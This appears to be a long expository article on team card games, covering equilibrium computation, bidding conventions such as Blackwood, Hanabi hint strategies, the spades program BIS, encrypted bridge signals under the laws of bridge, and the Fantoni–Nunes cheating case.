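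The older method was faster in the Kuhn games with many ranks, solving the 12-rank game in under two seconds. It starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly adds the one that would help most, so it never has to list every prescription. This can work because a good solution may need very few plans. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) tested plans in which one partner follows fixed instructions and the other may randomise. In their benchmark games, a handful of these plans was often enough to give the team its best possible guarantee, although finding the right ones can take a great deal of computing.

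### A small model of bridge bidding

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues mention bridge as an example of a team game but ran no experiments on it. For bidding, they refer to an earlier paper by Gimbert and colleagues, who built a simplified auction in which each player gets a private signal instead of a hand. The auction runs much as in bridge, but bids are plain numbers and the last player to bid becomes declarer. Declarer's pair scores the number bid if declarer can make it and loses that number if not.

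In one example the highest bid is 5. North and South each hold a spade or a diamond, and all four combinations are equally likely. East and West have no private information and can't make any bid. What North and South can make depends on both their signals:

| North holds | South holds | Highest bid North can make | Highest bid South can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | Spade | 0 | 2 |
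| Spade | Diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Spade | Spade | 4 | 2 |

With a spade, North would like to bid 4 if South also has a spade and 2 if not. In Gimbert and colleagues' solution, North bids 2 with a spade. South then passes with a diamond and bids 3 with a spade. South could never make 3, but bids it to signal that North should go on to 4. If North has a diamond and passes, South bids 2 with a spade and passes otherwise. The four combinations of hands then earn 0, 2, 2 and 4, an average of 2. If each player had only one chance to bid, North would have to stop at 2 and the average would fall to 1.5.

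East can interfere by bidding 3 right after North bids 2, which leaves South no room to send the signal. South passes, and East fails and loses 3 points. North and South would otherwise have scored 4 if South had a spade and 2 if South had a diamond, so the interference leaves them a point worse off in the first case and a point better off in the second. East can't tell which suit South has, so interfering makes no difference on average.

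Gimbert and colleagues also found a fast way to calculate the best guarantee if every player has to pass from their second turn onwards. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible deals times roughly the fourth power of the number of bids. In some auctions this restriction doesn't lower what a partnership can guarantee, but in the example above it rules out the sequence that reaches 4. They left open how much it lowers the guarantee in general. Real bridge bidding depends on long exchanges that the restriction rules out, so their result is far from solving the game.

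### How hard the calculation is in general

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows as the problems get bigger. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completed the classification of finding a Nash equilibrium when the partners on each side randomise independently.

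| Players | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | P | The time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size |
| A team against one | CLS-complete | A solution exists wherever small continuous improvements come to a stop, but reaching such a point may take very many steps |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | A solution exists because a path through a huge network must have another end, but finding that end may mean walking the whole path |

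CLS lies inside PPAD, so problems in CLS are no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD. PPAD is the class for finding equilibria in games where the players' interests can conflict in any way. Two-against-two games are therefore as hard as the general case, even though they have only two opposing interests. Earlier research had found that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games, and Anagnostides and colleagues see their theorem as an explanation.

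The theorem also covers approximate equilibria, but only if the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. It is still unknown whether the result holds for a fixed error, such as 1% of the stakes.

Finding just any equilibrium may not help a team much, as the example with everybody choosing 1 showed. Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium, the best one for a team facing a single opponent, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In a game given as a complete table of scores, like the coin game, shared private randomness removes this difficulty because the team becomes one player who chooses among pairs of actions.

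When cards are hidden, the problem is hard again even for teams that share a coin. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues show that calculating the best guarantee is NP-complete against one opponent and Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete between two teams. Problems in Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> could be solved quickly with an instant solver for NP problems. If two teams can't share a coin, the problem is complete for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some plan holds up against every possible reply, when checking the replies is itself hard.

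### What this means for playing bridge

These results concern families of games that grow without limit. On standard assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for every game in the family, but they don't show that bridge is too hard to play well. Bridge is a single game of fixed size, with a good deal of structure that a program could use. In the Kuhn poker results, one method ran out of memory on a game that another solved in seconds, which shows how far practice can differ from the worst case.

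The results explain why researchers cannot simply apply heads-up poker methods to a bridge partnership. They also explain why it is harder to check how good a partnership is. Measuring exploitability means finding the best reply to a policy, as researchers did for Cepheus. In a bridge auction, the reply must come from another pair with hidden hands, and Farina and colleagues note that finding a team's best reply is hard even when the other side's policy is fixed and known.

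Bridge becomes somewhat simpler after the auction, when the two defenders face a single opponent, the declarer. In this research, the defenders are a standard example of a team that can plan together only beforehand.

### A guarantee for the pair, not for either partner

If two bridge pairs found their best joint plans, and the partners in each pair could share randomness hidden from their opponents, each pair could be treated as a single coordinator. Their equilibria would then be interchangeable, as in heads-up poker, so either pair could safely play against opponents who had learned a different equilibrium.

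The same is not true within a pair. In the coin game, both partners can choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails, or both can choose 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Either plan guarantees 1/2. But if North follows one plan and South follows the other, they never match, and they score 0 whatever East does.

Separate coins don't protect North from this either. The guarantee of 1/4 holds whatever East does, but only if South also tosses a fair coin. If South always chooses 0, and East knows this and chooses 0 too, the team never scores however North plays, so North can guarantee nothing without relying on South.

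## How a bid or a hint tells a partner about hidden cards

North can rely on South only if both attach the same meanings to their bids. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how any group comes to share such meanings. He modelled the problem with a small game that researchers still use.

### Lewis's signalling game

A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and has to choose an act. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes a version with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, in which each state has exactly one right act. Both players score 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start.

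Suppose the sender looks at a card, which is equally likely to be red or black, and raises her left or right hand. The receiver then names the colour. "Left for red, right for black" is a perfect code, and so is the reverse. If the sender uses one and the receiver uses the other, the receiver is wrong every time, although blind guessing would be right half the time. With N states and N signals there are N! perfect codes (24 for four states), because the sender can assign the signals to the states in any order. If the states are equally likely, two strangers who each pick a perfect code at random succeed with probability 1/N, which is no better than blind guessing.

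Some equilibria of this game involve no communication. If the sender always raises her left hand and the receiver always says "red", neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Partners can rely on a code only if each knows that the other knows it. Suppose North and South have read the same bridge book, which teaches players to bid four no trumps to ask how many aces their partner holds. If North isn't sure that South has read it, North may avoid the bid, because South might pass and leave them in a contract neither wants. If North is sure, but South doesn't know that North has read the book, South can't tell whether North is asking about aces or offering to play in no trumps. Doubts at further levels, such as whether South knows that North has read the book, can cause the same trouble.

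Lewis therefore required common knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains roughly as everyone knowing something, everyone knowing that everyone knows it, and so on. Some philosophers think this requirement is too strong. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice in Lewis's model with natural selection or simple learning, so a code can arise without anyone reasoning about what others know. Agents in self-play develop their codes in much the same way, by repeating what has worked. Two strangers at a card table have no shared history to learn from, so they need to agree on a code or guess it correctly.

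Someone can also follow a convention without realising that it is one. The encyclopedia gives Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. A card player who has had only one partner may likewise not realise that their signals are conventions.

### Asking for aces in bridge

The question about aces is a real convention that Easley Blackwood devised in 1933. It helps a pair decide whether to bid a slam, a contract to win 12 or all 13 tricks. Slams earn large bonuses, but a pair that bids one and fails also loses the points it would have scored for a safer contract. If the opponents hold two aces, they can often win two tricks immediately and defeat a 12-trick contract.

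Taken literally, four no trumps is an undertaking to win ten tricks without trumps. Under the Blackwood convention, it is a question, and partner replies by steps:

| Reply | Aces held |
|---|---|
| Five clubs | None or all four |
| Five diamonds | One |
| Five hearts | Two |
| Five spades | Three |

A player who replies five diamonds may have hardly any diamonds. The bid is simply the second step above the question.

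Suppose that North and South have agreed on spades as trumps, and North holds:

♠ A K J 8 6 3  ♥ K Q J 5  ♦ K 4  ♣ A

North has two aces and wants to know about the other two. A reply of five clubs means South has either no aces or all four, and North's aces rule out all four. Two aces are therefore missing, and North stops at five spades. If South replies five diamonds, only one ace is missing and North bids six spades. If South replies five hearts, the pair has all four aces. North can then consider bidding seven, perhaps after bidding five no trumps to ask for kings, which South shows with a similar series of replies.

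The opponents hear the bids and are entitled to know what they mean, but they learn less than North does. After the reply of five hearts, North knows that South has the aces of hearts and diamonds, because North holds the other two. East has no ace and knows only that South has two of the four, which leaves six possible pairs. After a reply of five diamonds, North has two possibilities to consider, while an opponent with no aces has four and an opponent with one ace has three.

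*Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards* (Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff, 1990) uses Blackwood to illustrate that a public message is most informative to the person whose own cards complement it. Encrypted signals, covered in the next section, exploit this deliberately.

Later versions of Blackwood convey more information with the same few replies. In Roman Blackwood, five clubs shows no aces or three, five diamonds shows one or four, and five hearts shows two. The questioner can usually tell none from three by the strength partner has already shown. Most tournament players now use Roman Key Card Blackwood, which counts the king of trumps as a fifth ace and also gives some information about the queen of trumps. These codes do the same job as the original better, which fits Lewis's account because he did not require alternative conventions to be equally good.

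A more elaborate code is also easier to forget. One variant lets a player with no cards in a suit ask about aces in the other suits. Many players, including some experts, refuse to use it because forgetting the agreement could be disastrous.

### How few messages a bridge auction allows

If East and West always pass, an auction is a rising series of bids by North and South. Each of the 35 possible bids either appears in the series or doesn't, and the order is fixed, so there are 2<sup>35</sup> series, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup>. (Counting which partner bids first roughly doubles the number.) A player can hold any of 6.35 × 10<sup>11</sup> hands, so even if the partners used every series to describe North's hand alone, each series would have to cover about 18 hands on average. The partners' two hands can be dealt in about 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> ways.

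Most of these series are useless in practice because they end too high. Exactly half end in seven no trumps, a contract to win every trick. Only 2<sup>19</sup> (524,288), or one in 65,536, end at four spades or below. A pair with ordinary cards therefore has to describe them using only a small fraction of the series that the rules allow.

Each bid in bridge raises the lowest contract the pair can still reach. This makes bids different from what economists call "cheap talk", messages that have no direct consequences and commit nobody. If clubs are trumps, a Blackwood reply of five diamonds, which shows one ace, takes the pair past five clubs. A questioner who needed two aces from partner must then bid six clubs or look for another contract. Blackwood himself advised asking the question with clubs as trumps only when holding at least two aces, so that a reply showing one makes six clubs reasonable.

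Jeff Rubens designed a variant called Kickback to save this space. A player asks for aces with the four-level bid just above the trump suit, which is four diamonds when clubs are trumps and four hearts when diamonds are. But four hearts can also be a natural bid. In one example, West had bid hearts twice and the pair had then agreed on diamonds. East bid four hearts to ask for aces. West took it as support for hearts and passed, and they missed a good chance to bid and win all 13 tricks in diamonds. Both players knew Kickback, but they had no firm agreement on whether it applied to that auction.

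Opponents can make the shortage worse by bidding over four no trumps, which may make the usual replies unavailable. Blackwood's rules then give the replies new meanings. A pass shows no aces, the next suit up shows one, the suit above that shows two, and so on. The pass has a meaning only because the partners have agreed on what the other calls would mean.

### What a single number shows in spades

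Spades partners can tell each other even less, since each bids only once. A high bid suggests high cards or many spades, while a nil bid suggests few cards likely to win a trick. After a nil bid, the bidder's partner also knows to expect no help with their own bid and to cover any card that might win the nil bidder a trick.

BIS, a program built by Cohensius and colleagues, shows how a player can use this information. It first estimates how many tricks its hand will win. For example, a king in a five-card side suit counts as 0.678 of a trick, the chance that both opponents hold at least two cards in the suit and so can't trump the second round. It then estimates how safe a nil bid would be. For each possible holding in a suit, Cohensius and colleagues simulated 100,000 deals of the remaining cards and recorded how often that suit would make the nil fail. BIS multiplies the four suits' chances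 of not causing a failure, with a small correction if the hand has no cards in one of them.

These estimates ignore what the other players have bid. To account for those bids, Cohensius and colleagues trained a statistical model on two million rounds in which an earlier version of their program had bid nil. The model converts the estimate for a hand into a chance of success for each of the 2,955 possible sequences of earlier bids. Bidding nil on the same hand is safer if partner has bid high, because partner then probably has the high cards to cover it.

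Usually, BIS bids nil if it expects to gain more than 25 points from the nil itself. Since a nil gains or loses 100 points, the chance of success, p, must satisfy:

100p − 100(1 − p) > 25, or p > 0.625

Suppose that BIS's partner has bid 1, the next opponent has bid 3, and BIS's own cards give a nil bid an estimated 80% chance of success. The model lowers this estimate to 65%. The expected gain is then 30 points, which is just enough for BIS to still bid nil.

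Cohensius and colleagues tested how much the earlier bids were worth by playing BIS against a version that ignored them when judging a nil. The full version won 51.2% of games. This small advantage accounts for about a quarter of BIS's improvement over the best older bidding program they tested. The test measured the value of all the earlier bids, including those of opponents.

BIS also did well against people in more than 400,000 rounds on a mobile app, where two BIS programs played against a human partnered with a third. The all-BIS pair won 56% of games, compared with 54% for the app's previous bidding program. BIS succeeded in 68.8% of its nil bids and people in 63.2% of theirs. The true advantage may be larger, because the records left out unfinished games, and people often quit when they were losing badly.

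Two BIS partners can also use a convention called Big 5. If the first of them to bid says 5, it means "please bid nil". The bidder promises the ace or king of spades, a hand worth four to six tricks, and a card above the ten in every side suit it holds. The other partner can then risk a nil with the king or queen of spades, which would normally be too dangerous.

This means a player can no longer bid 5 just because they expect five tricks. Without the right high cards, they have to bid 4. If the pair then takes five tricks, it scores 41 points instead of 50, not counting the partner's bid, and the extra trick brings it closer to the penalty for ten extras. Cohensius and colleagues put the loss at 9 or 20 points, depending on that penalty, and judge that the additional successful nils are worth more.

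When a BIS pair is more than 100 points behind, the first bidder bids 6 instead of 5 to ask their partner to bid "blind nil", a nil bid for double stakes that some versions of spades allow before a player has looked at their cards. The first bidder must now have the ace of spades, because otherwise their partner would hold it one time in three, and a nil bid always fails with that card.

### A hint in Hanabi, read literally and by convention

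Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are playing Hanabi in that order, and nobody has played a card yet. Ann points to one card in Cal's hand and says it is red. The card is a red 2, which nobody can play until a red 1 is on the table.

From the literal meaning of the hint, Cal learns that this card is red and that his other four are not, but Ben learns nothing about his own cards. If Ben can see three 1s in the other players' hands, 12 of the 40 cards he can't see are 1s, so the group has a 70% chance of losing a life if he plays a card at random.

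Now suppose the players have agreed that a hint about a single card means "play it". Ben can see that Cal's card is a red 2, so Ann's hint makes sense only if a red 1 will be on the table before Cal's turn. Ann can't have been counting on a card in her own hand, because she can't see it, and Cal has no other red card. The red 1 must be in Ben's hand, and by agreement he takes it to be his newest card. Ben plays that card without a hint about it, and Cal follows with the red 2.

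Players call this a finesse. Cal can't interpret the hint he received until Ben has moved. If Cal's card had been a red 1, Ben would have seen it and done something else, and Cal would then have played his card as a 1. Cal therefore learns from Ben's move which red card he has.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines 193 plays of this type from two-player games on a public website. In each, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another card from the same hand that no hint had touched. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays would have been expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

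### One hint that informs every player

A finesse gets two cards played with one hint. A computer can pass on more information by using a method from puzzles in which each person sees everyone's hat except their own.

*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) gives a simple version for four players. Alice counts how many of the other three have a playable leftmost card, then gives a colour hint if the number is even and a rank hint if it is odd. In the example, Carol's and Dan's leftmost cards are playable and Bob's isn't, so Alice gives a colour hint. Bob sees two playable cards, so he knows that his own isn't playable, because a third would make the total odd. Carol sees only Dan's, so hers must be playable to make the total even. Dan works out that his is playable in the same way.

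*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, a 2015 article in *Mathematics Magazine*, extends the idea to five players with four cards each. In the simpler of its two strategies, players give each hand a number for the move its owner should make. Numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding one of them. Players use a fixed list of priorities to choose the best move, so everyone who can see a hand gives it the same number.

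The player giving the hint adds up the numbers of the other four hands and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. Eight types of hint stand for the possible results. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players means 4, 5, 6 or 7. If c<sub>i</sub> is the number of player i's hand and g is the number that the hint stands for, then:

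g = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub> + c<sub>4</sub> (mod 8)

Each player starts with g and subtracts the three numbers they can see, again modulo 8, to get their own number. In the article's example, the hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. These add up to 6, so the hinting player gives a colour hint to the third player to their left.

| Player to the left | Sum of the other three numbers | 6 minus that sum (mod 8) | Move |
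|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | Play the first card |
| Second | 2 | 4 | Discard the first card |
| Third | 6 | 0 | Play the first card |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | Play the third card |

A single choice among eight gives each of four players one of eight instructions. This works because each player already knows three of the four numbers, and each is missing a different one.

The second strategy uses the same arithmetic to identify cards. For one card in each hand, the players keep a table of every colour and rank it might still be, based only on what everyone knows. They divide these possibilities into eight groups, many containing a single card, and the owner learns from the hint which group contains the card. Two hints about the same card always identify it, unless the players no longer need it.

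A million simulated games with each strategy gave these results. For comparison, the last row shows players who cheat by looking at their own cards:

| Strategy | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Hints recommend moves | 23.00 | 16% |
| Hints identify cards | 24.68 | 76% |
| Players look at their own cards | 24.87 | 91% |

Players who used hints to identify cards therefore did almost as well as players who could see everything.

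The article suggests that people could learn the first strategy with a little practice, but describes the second as hard to use. Each player would have to keep track of the possible identities of cards in all five hands, divide them up exactly as everyone else does, and do the sums without a mistake. If one player miscounts, the result is a wrong instruction that looks just like a right one. The simpler strategy also has a timing problem. Two players may each be advised to play a red 2, and the second to do so will lose a life. The strategy therefore limits how long players may act on old recommendations.

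The code is also almost impossible for a stranger to guess. There are 40,320 ways to match the eight hints to the eight numbers, and the list of priorities could differ too. By contrast, *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* calls it intuitive that a hint about a particular card means "play it now". Some philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and on that view the code is more arbitrary than the "play it now" convention. Both need a partner who follows the same rule, but a new partner is far more likely to think of "play it now" without being told.

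### When it pays to mislead

Poker players have good reason to make their bets hard to interpret. Suppose that there are 100 chips in the pot and a player makes a final bet of 100. The opponent has a middling hand that beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. If x is the share of these bets that are bluffs, a call earns on average:

200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100

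This is zero when x is 1/3, so if a player bluffs with one in three of these bets, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. If the player never bluffed, the opponent could safely fold every time, and strong hands would win nothing beyond the pot.

In a partnership, the same lie reaches a partner who wants to believe it. Suppose that North sees which of two equally likely states is true and announces one of them. South and East both hear this, and both act on it. The team gains 1 point if South is right and loses k points if East is right. If North lies at random with probability e, up to 1/2, then South and East are each right with probability 1 − e, and the team's average score is:

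(1 − e)(1 − k)

If k is less than 1, the information is worth more to South than to East, so every lie lowers the score. When k is 0.4, the team averages 0.6 if North always tells the truth and 0.45 if North lies a quarter of the time. If k is more than 1, North does best to give no information, either by lying half the time or by staying silent. The secret coin in the previous section avoids this trade-off because it lets South, but not East, know when North is lying.

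If South has nothing left to decide, South's point no longer depends on the announcement, and North should mislead East as much as possible. The same applies if South's own cards already reveal the truth. For example, a bridge player who holds three aces will not believe a partner who claims to have two, but an opponent might.

In bridge, declarer can deceive the defenders without misleading a partner, because partner's cards are face up and declarer plays both hands. For example, declarer can win a trick with the king while holding the queen, hoping a defender will think the other defender has the queen. A defender's deception can also mislead the other defender. One common signal is to play an unnecessarily high card in a suit and a lower one on the next round, which shows a holding of only two cards and invites partner to lead the suit again so that the signaller can trump it. A defender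 who does this with three cards may persuade declarer to waste a high trump. But unless partner has only forced plays left, partner may lead the suit again when the signaller still has a card in it and can't trump, giving away the trick that would have defeated the contract.

The order of bidding matters in the same way in spades. The partners of the third and fourth bidders have already bid, so a false number can no longer mislead them into a bad bid. BIS takes advantage of this when the opponents are about to win the game. If nobody has bid nil and the four bids would total at least 11, BIS changes its own bid to make the total 14. There are only 13 tricks, so at least one side must fail. BIS's bid then no longer describes its hand, but the pair is still bound by the contract.

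Cohensius and colleagues also considered letting BIS bid blind nil in last position whenever the other three bids were high, because another player is then more likely to hold the ace of spades. They warn that it should do so only occasionally, or opponents could bid unrealistically high to lure it into a foolish nil. The third bidder could do this without misleading their partner's bid, since the partner has already bid, but their side would still lose points. If a pair bids a total of 9 and fails when it could have made 6, it scores −90 instead of 60, a difference of 150 points, while a failed blind nil loses the other side 200.

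A false bid or signal also affects later hands. Lewis remarks that a man who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention. His lie works only because other speakers usually tell the truth, and false bids and signals work only because players usually give honest ones. Lewis argues that people follow a convention because others have followed it before, which leads them to expect that others will do so again. A bridge player who often gives false signals weakens that expectation in their partner as well as in their opponents, and the partner may then ignore an honest signal when it matters.

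## Which secret signals the rules of bridge forbid, and why

A false bid can mislead partner as well as the opponents, so a pair would do better with bids that only partner can understand. The simplest way to do this is to agree on what the bids mean and keep the agreement secret, but the laws of bridge forbid secret agreements. The laws also forbid partners to inform each other through anything but their bids and the cards they play. However, a pair can use a method that the opponents can't read even after the pair has fully explained it, and players disagree about whether such methods should be legal.

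### What the laws require

The World Bridge Federation (WBF) publishes the laws, and its website still listed the 2017 edition ahead of its August 2026 championships. The WBF invited suggestions for the next edition in *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (2022), but no draft seems to be public yet. *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) announced new versions of Law 73, on communication and deception, and Law 89, on prohibited behaviour, effective from January 2024.

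Law 40 covers agreements between partners, whether they discussed them or developed them by playing together. Partners must make their agreements available to the opponents before play. If an opponent asks what a bid means, the bidder's partner must explain everything they know about it from the partnership's agreements and experience, but need not explain what bridge players generally know. A pair that secretly swapped the Blackwood replies for one ace and two aces would break this law, even though each bid would be legal in itself.

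Players may still lie with a psychic bid, which deliberately and grossly misstates a hand's strength or the length of a suit. For example, South might open one spade with two small spades and hardly any high cards, hoping to stop East and West from finding their own spade contract. Law 40 allows this as long as North has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If South does it repeatedly, North will start to allow for it, and the habit becomes an agreement that the pair must disclose. The revised Law 73 also lets a player deceive an opponent with a call or a card, as long as the deception isn't protected by a "concealed partnership understanding or experience".

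Partners can also give information away without meaning to. Players usually bid quickly when a decision is easy and more slowly when it is difficult. Under Law 73, players should keep a steady tempo, but an unintended pause is not an offence. Opponents may draw conclusions from the pause at their own risk, but the player's partner must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. It is an offence to hesitate on purpose to mislead an opponent, for example before playing one's only card in a suit.

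Under Law 16, if a player's pause, remark or gesture suggests one action over another, that player's partner may not choose the suggested action when the other is a "logical alternative". A logical alternative is an action that a significant proportion of similar players, using the same methods, would seriously consider and that some might choose.

The WBF's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) describes an auction in which North bids four hearts, East passes after a long hesitation, South passes, and West bids four spades. East's hesitation suggests a hand that was almost worth a bid, which makes it safer for West to bid. If passing was a logical alternative, West had to pass. In another example, South hesitates before bidding six diamonds, and North goes on to seven and makes it. If the director decides that North could reasonably have passed, the pair scores only for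 six diamonds with an extra trick. The director can make this ruling without deciding whether North was cheating.

Deliberate signals outside the bidding and play are much more serious. The original 2017 version of Law 73 called it "the gravest possible offence" for partners to exchange information by prearranged methods that the laws do not authorize. The revised Laws 73 and 89 omit the phrase, but the prohibition remains.

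| What the partners do | Example | Position under the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an agreement secret | A bid of one heart secretly shows spades | Law 40 forbids it |
| Reveal something by accident | A long pause before a pass | No offence, but partner may not use it |
| Signal by prearrangement outside the bids and cards | The angle of a card on the table | Law 73 forbids it |
| Disclose a method that depends on a hidden key | A high card means "even" or "odd" depending on who holds an ace | Law 40's disclosure rule does not clearly forbid it, but regulators may |

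### Winkler's keys

The mathematician Peter Winkler described the last kind of method in a series of articles in the early 1980s. *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence* begins with a pack of three cards, the king, queen and jack of spades, dealt to players A, B and C. A wants to answer a yes-or-no question from B while C listens.

Suppose C has revealed that he holds the jack. A can then say, "The answer is yes if I hold the king and no if I hold the queen." B holds the other card, so he knows which one A has, but C doesn't know. Which card A holds is the key to the message, and Winkler calls it a passive key because the opponent provided it.

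If C reveals nothing, A and B can try to make an active key. A, who holds the king, guesses that B has the queen and announces, "I hold either the king or the queen." If B has the queen, B says, "So do I," and they have a key. If B has the jack, B says so, and they give up on sending the message. This works half the time, since B is equally likely to hold the queen or the jack.

Bridge players have few bids to spare, so Winkler recommends trying to make a key only with bids that also help the pair find a good contract. In one of his methods, West opens one spade and East replies three no trumps to show support for spades and either the ace or the king. A West who is interested in a slam will usually hold the other one. Both partners then know who has which card, but opponents who can see neither card do not.

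The meaning of West's next bid depends on the key. If West holds the king of spades, a bid of four diamonds shows a control in diamonds, such as the ace, which stops the opponents from winning the first two tricks in the suit. If West holds the ace of spades, the same bid denies a diamond control. East knows the key and understands the bid at once. The opponent who makes the opening lead would like to attack the suit that East and West cannot control, but does not know whether it is diamonds. Winkler points out that this opponent may still guess correctly, and then the encryption gains nothing.

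He also argues that such methods satisfy the duty of disclosure, because the pair tells the opponents the whole rule, including the part about the ace and king. A player who holds three aces and hears partner show one knows which ace partner has, but nobody expects them to tell the opponents, because they worked it out from their own hand.

### A signal that declarer cannot read

Defenders can use encryption to inform each other without informing declarer. For example, South is playing in six spades, having shown no aces when North asked during the auction. North's hand, the dummy, has every ace except the ace of clubs, so one of the defenders must hold it. Each defender can tell which of them has it by looking at their own hand, but South does not know.

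South must lose a trick to that ace and can't afford to lose another. The diamonds are:

- Dummy (North): A K J 5 4
- South: 10 9 6 3
- East and West between them: Q 8 7 2

South leads a diamond to dummy's ace, returns to hand in another suit and leads a second diamond. By now West has played the 8 and the 2, in either order, and East has played the 7. Only the queen is missing. If West has it, South must play dummy's jack. If East has it, it is East's last diamond, so South must play the king to capture it.

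West wants to tell East whether West began with an even or an odd number of diamonds, so that East can work out how many South has and decide which cards to keep. In an ordinary signal, a high card followed by a low one shows an even number, and low followed by high shows an odd number. But South can also use this signal to locate the queen. East has it if West started with two diamonds, the 8 and the 2, and West has it if West started with three.

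Suppose that the defenders instead use the ace of clubs as a key. If West has it, high-low means "even" as usual. If East has it, high-low means "odd". They explain this rule to South. The possibilities are:

| West's diamonds | Who has the ace of clubs | Order of West's cards | Number of possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 2 | West | 8, then 2 | 352,716 |
| 8 2 | East | 2, then 8 | 352,716 |
| Q 8 2 | West | 2, then 8 | 293,930 |
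| Q 8 2 | East | 8, then 2 | 352,716 |

The last column gives the number of ways to divide the defenders' other 21 cards. In the first row, for example, West has two diamonds and the ace of clubs, so there are 352,716 ways to choose West's other ten cards from those 21.

If West plays the 8 first, the queen is equally likely to be with either defender. If West plays the 2 first, the odds are 6 to 5 that East has it. In both cases, playing the king is at least as good for South as playing the jack. The king wins in the first two rows, which make up 705,432 of the 1,352,078 deals, or 52.2%. South would have had the same chance if West had sent no signal. But East knows who has the ace of clubs, so East can easily read the signal.

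If West plays the ace of clubs after signalling with the 8 and then the 2, South can work out that West began with two diamonds and that East has the queen. South's chance rises from 52.2% to 100%, provided that West signalled honestly. South may therefore lead a club before playing diamonds, hoping to draw out the ace. If this works, West should stop signalling, because South could then read the signal as easily as East.

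These figures ignore other clues, such as the defenders' lengths in the other suits. The encryption is also weaker if South can guess the key. Let r be the probability that West has the ace of clubs, and suppose West is otherwise equally likely to have an even or odd number of diamonds. After a high-low signal, the probability that West has an even number is r. If the bidding makes South 80% sure that West has the ace, South can read the signal correctly 80% of the time.

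The ace works like the secret coin that let partners tell the truth on heads and lie on tails, but the defenders get it from the deal instead of arranging it themselves. Other facts can also serve as keys. In *Encrypted bidding*, an online discussion started by DinDIP (2010), one player suggested using the defenders' points (four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack). If declarer has shown 15 or 16 of the 40 points and dummy has 10, each defender knows partner's total to within one point, while declarer knows only the defenders' combined total. The key could then be which defender has more points. It would be unreliable when the defenders are nearly equal, because a defender with 7 points could not tell whether partner had 7 or 8.

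### The argument over banning encrypted signals

Law 40 lets regulators ban particular conventions even if a pair discloses them. According to DinDIP, the rules of the WBF, the American Contract Bridge League and the Australian Bridge Federation explicitly banned encrypted signals in 2010, but did not seem to ban encrypted bidding. David Stevenson, a tournament director for the European Bridge League, replied that encrypted bidding was legal in England and, as he read them, under the WBF's guidelines. Another player had used it in England but found that it seldom produced a key.

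The reasons regulators would ban encrypted signals in defence but not in bidding can only be inferred. One possible reason is that declarer plays alone and has no partner to share a key with, so encrypted defence helps only one side, whereas both pairs can use encryption during the auction. Another is that defenders can find a key more easily, because the bidding and the sight of dummy often provide one, while a bidding pair usually has to use a bid to create one.

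Another, more general argument for a ban is that disclosure exists so that opponents can respond to what a bid or signal means. When defenders tell declarer that a high card shows an even or an odd number, depending on a card declarer can't see, they have met the duty to disclose but given declarer nothing useful. Such a rule may also be hard for an ordinary player to work through at the table.

Those who would allow encrypted signals can reply that the information comes from the cards and that declarer is free to look for the key. Encryption is also hard to separate from ordinary bidding. Stevenson described a common reply that shows either the king of clubs or the kings of both diamonds and hearts. The partner who asked can normally tell which from their own hand, but the opponents may not be able to. Stevenson asked whether this was encrypted too. Another player in the discussion suggested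 that it was not, because a given hand always gets the same reply. In an encrypted method, the bid for the same holding changes with the key.

That distinction would let regulators ban encryption without banning Blackwood, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Winkler considers encrypted defensive signals the hardest of his methods for non-experts to use, so they would probably give experienced pairs a further advantage over casual ones. Regulators could reasonably ban them at local clubs and allow them in championships.

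### The Fantoni–Nunes case

Signals outside the bids and cards are clearly illegal but can be hard to prove. In *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), the Court of Arbitration for Sport had to decide whether two professionals had used such signals while representing Monaco at the 2014 European championships.

Maaijke Mevius, an amateur player from the Netherlands, studied videos of six of the pair's 13 matches. She noticed that they placed their opening leads on the table unnaturally, and suspected that a vertical card showed an unseen ace, king or queen in the suit. She sent her observations to the professional player Kit Woolsey, who examined ten matches. In his version, a vertical card could also show that the leader had no other card in the suit. He found that the rule correctly predicted the orientation of 82 of 85 leads.

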